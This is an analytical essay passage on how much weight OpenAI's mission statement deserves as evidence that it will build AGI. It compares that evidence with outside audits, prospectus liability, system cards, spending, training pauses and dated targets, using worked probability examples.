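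The degree works as a signal because it costs able workers less. If it cost everyone 0.6, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it. A mission statement has this problem because it costs almost nothing to write, whether or not the company can build AGI. A data centre is a better signal because a company with good models can earn the money back more easily than one with bad models.

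Even so, a costly signal shows only what a company's leaders believe. If they are wrong about how close they are to AGI, they will spend the money just as willingly.

### Whether companies act on their missions

Management researchers have long studied whether mission statements make any difference, and most have looked at profits and other measures of performance. Bart and Baetz (1994), in *Does Mission Matter?*, examined 136 large Canadian organisations and concluded that a mission statement by itself may be of little value. Old Dominion University's *Business Prof's Research Quoted in Sunday New York Times* (2007) reports a later study by the management professor Barbara Bartkus and two colleagues, who found that most elements of a mission statement had little or no effect on financial success. They thought many executives might see missions as a public relations tool, though some valued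 the discussions that went into writing them.

Other studies have found benefits, and a few have found small negative effects. *Looking for the value of mission statements* (Desmidt, Prinzie and Decramer, 2011) combined the results because the effect was still unclear after two decades of research.

OpenAI's mission is not to make money, so it is more relevant to ask whether companies do what their missions describe than whether they succeed financially. One comparison of missions with conduct found that companies whose missions mentioned social issues, such as the environment or diversity, behaved differently on those issues. But companies that mentioned employees, customers or communities treated those groups no differently from companies that didn't mention them. The researchers thought companies probably named these groups because of outside pressure.

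OpenAI's mission has both kinds of wording. Few companies mention AGI, and none has to, so the word probably reflects what OpenAI works on. "All of humanity" is more like a reference to customers or communities, since almost any company would happily say it benefits people. By this analogy, the mission is better evidence that OpenAI is pursuing AGI than that people will benefit from it.

### Better evidence, in order

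Six other kinds of evidence deserve more weight than the mission statement. The ranking below is a judgement about how much each kind could reveal about a company's ability to automate AI research, and how hard that evidence would be to fake.

Outside audits deserve the most weight because someone other than the company examines the evidence. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model, but wrote that it would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. Few companies would publish such criticism of themselves. But auditors have a reason to be gentle,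 since they need the company's permission to return, and the company largely controls what they see.

Statements that carry legal liability come next. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States, as Anthropic has been preparing to do, must publish a prospectus, and investors can sue if it contains a false statement that matters to them. This makes specific figures more believable, such as how much the company spends on research computing, but it doesn't make a mission much more believable. OpenAI's non-profit reports its mission on a tax return that an officer signs under penalty of perjury, but a purpose is almost impossible to prove false. Liability also encourages companies to exaggerate dangers, because leaving out a real risk can lead to a lawsuit, while warning about a remote one rarely does. A prospectus may therefore mention loss of control only because the company's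 lawyers were careful.

System cards rank third. The one for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated High for self-improvement, directly addresses what the model can do, and outsiders can repeat some kinds of test once a model is on sale. But OpenAI chose the tests and set the threshold. A high rating makes a model look impressive but can also bring expensive safeguards, so a company could have reasons to push a rating in either direction. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that current tests mainly cover software engineering.

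Spending shows that a company is serious, but not that it is right. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions Stargate, a project to invest $500 billion in AI over four years, which OpenAI announced in January 2025. Announcing an investment costs less than making it, and if outside investors supply the money, they bear much of the loss if the project fails. A company may also spend heavily just because its rivals do.

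How a company divides its research spending would be more informative than the total. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest tracking the share spent on capital, such as computers, rather than on people. If AI were replacing researchers, the capital share should rise. It would also rise if chips became more expensive, which is one reason they recommend combining several measures. They also suggest that governments collect these figures in confidence, since companies may not want rivals to see them.

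A pause that sets a company back is good evidence of its caution but much weaker evidence of its ability. By its own account, OpenAI lost ground to competitors when it paused training in September. But a company loses least by pausing when it has nothing good to release, the reverse of what Spence's argument requires. A company whose model was late or disappointing could even blame the delay on safety and make the model sound dangerously powerful. This is less of a worry with OpenAI, because other evidence shows that its models are strong.

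Dated targets deserve the least weight until the date arrives. It was easy for OpenAI to announce a March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, and an ambitious target helps to attract money and staff. But the target is definite enough to check when the date comes. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", which sets no date by which he could be proved wrong.

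Suppose a company that will be first to AGI has a 60% chance of meeting such a target and any other company has a 10% chance. Meeting it would have a likelihood ratio of 6 and raise the 5% from the first example to 24%. Missing it would have a ratio of 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44 and lower the 5% to about 2.3%. These figures only make sense if someone outside the company decides whether it succeeded, because a company that judges its own work, as OpenAI did with its research intern, has a reason to be generous.

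### If the mission helps OpenAI succeed

One could reply that missions affect what companies build. A mission may attract engineers, as OpenAI's founders hoped, and help managers decide which project gets more computing power. The Lazaridis Institute's *Do mission statements matter to employees* offers some support. It describes research on 83 large North American firms in which missions affected performance, mainly by changing how employees behaved, but only when employees felt connected to the mission.

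This is a good objection to treating the mission as just publicity. The example with 20 companies assumed that a mission doesn't affect a strong company's chances. If it raised the odds of success by a fifth, a strong company's chance would go from 17% to about 20%. That gain is much smaller than the rise from 5% to 17% that comes from learning that the company is strong.

Most of the mission's effects would also be visible in other ways. If it has helped OpenAI hire better researchers, OpenAI's models should be better. Someone who raises their estimate because of the models, and raises it again because the mission attracted the people who built them, has counted the same advantage twice.

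The mission could be more useful for predicting choices that OpenAI has not yet made. If money became scarce, the company might have to cut either its research on automating AI development or the products that bring in most of its revenue. It would be more likely to protect the research if it were committed to AGI, and the products if it mainly used AGI to attract staff and investors. The mission makes it somewhat more likely that OpenAI would protect the research, but what it actually cut would be far better evidence.

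The same method works for a change of mission. Suppose there is a 2% chance that OpenAI has quietly given up on AGI. A company that had given up might have a 50% chance of removing AGI from its mission within a year, and one that hadn't might have a 10% chance of doing so for some other reason, such as legal advice or a new definition. Removal would then be five times as likely if OpenAI had given up, so seeing it would raise the 2% to about 9%. If OpenAI left the mission alone for the year, the 2% would fall only to about 1.1%.

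Some changes would be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than of its abilities. Withdrawing the Charter's promise to help a careful rival that was close to AGI would suggest that OpenAI meant to keep racing, but not that it was winning. Replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence" would take as little effort as writing the original wording, and OpenAI could do it with or without a breakthrough. Removing AGI altogether would be more convincing if the company also moved its computers from research to other work, but that move would be better evidence than the new wording.
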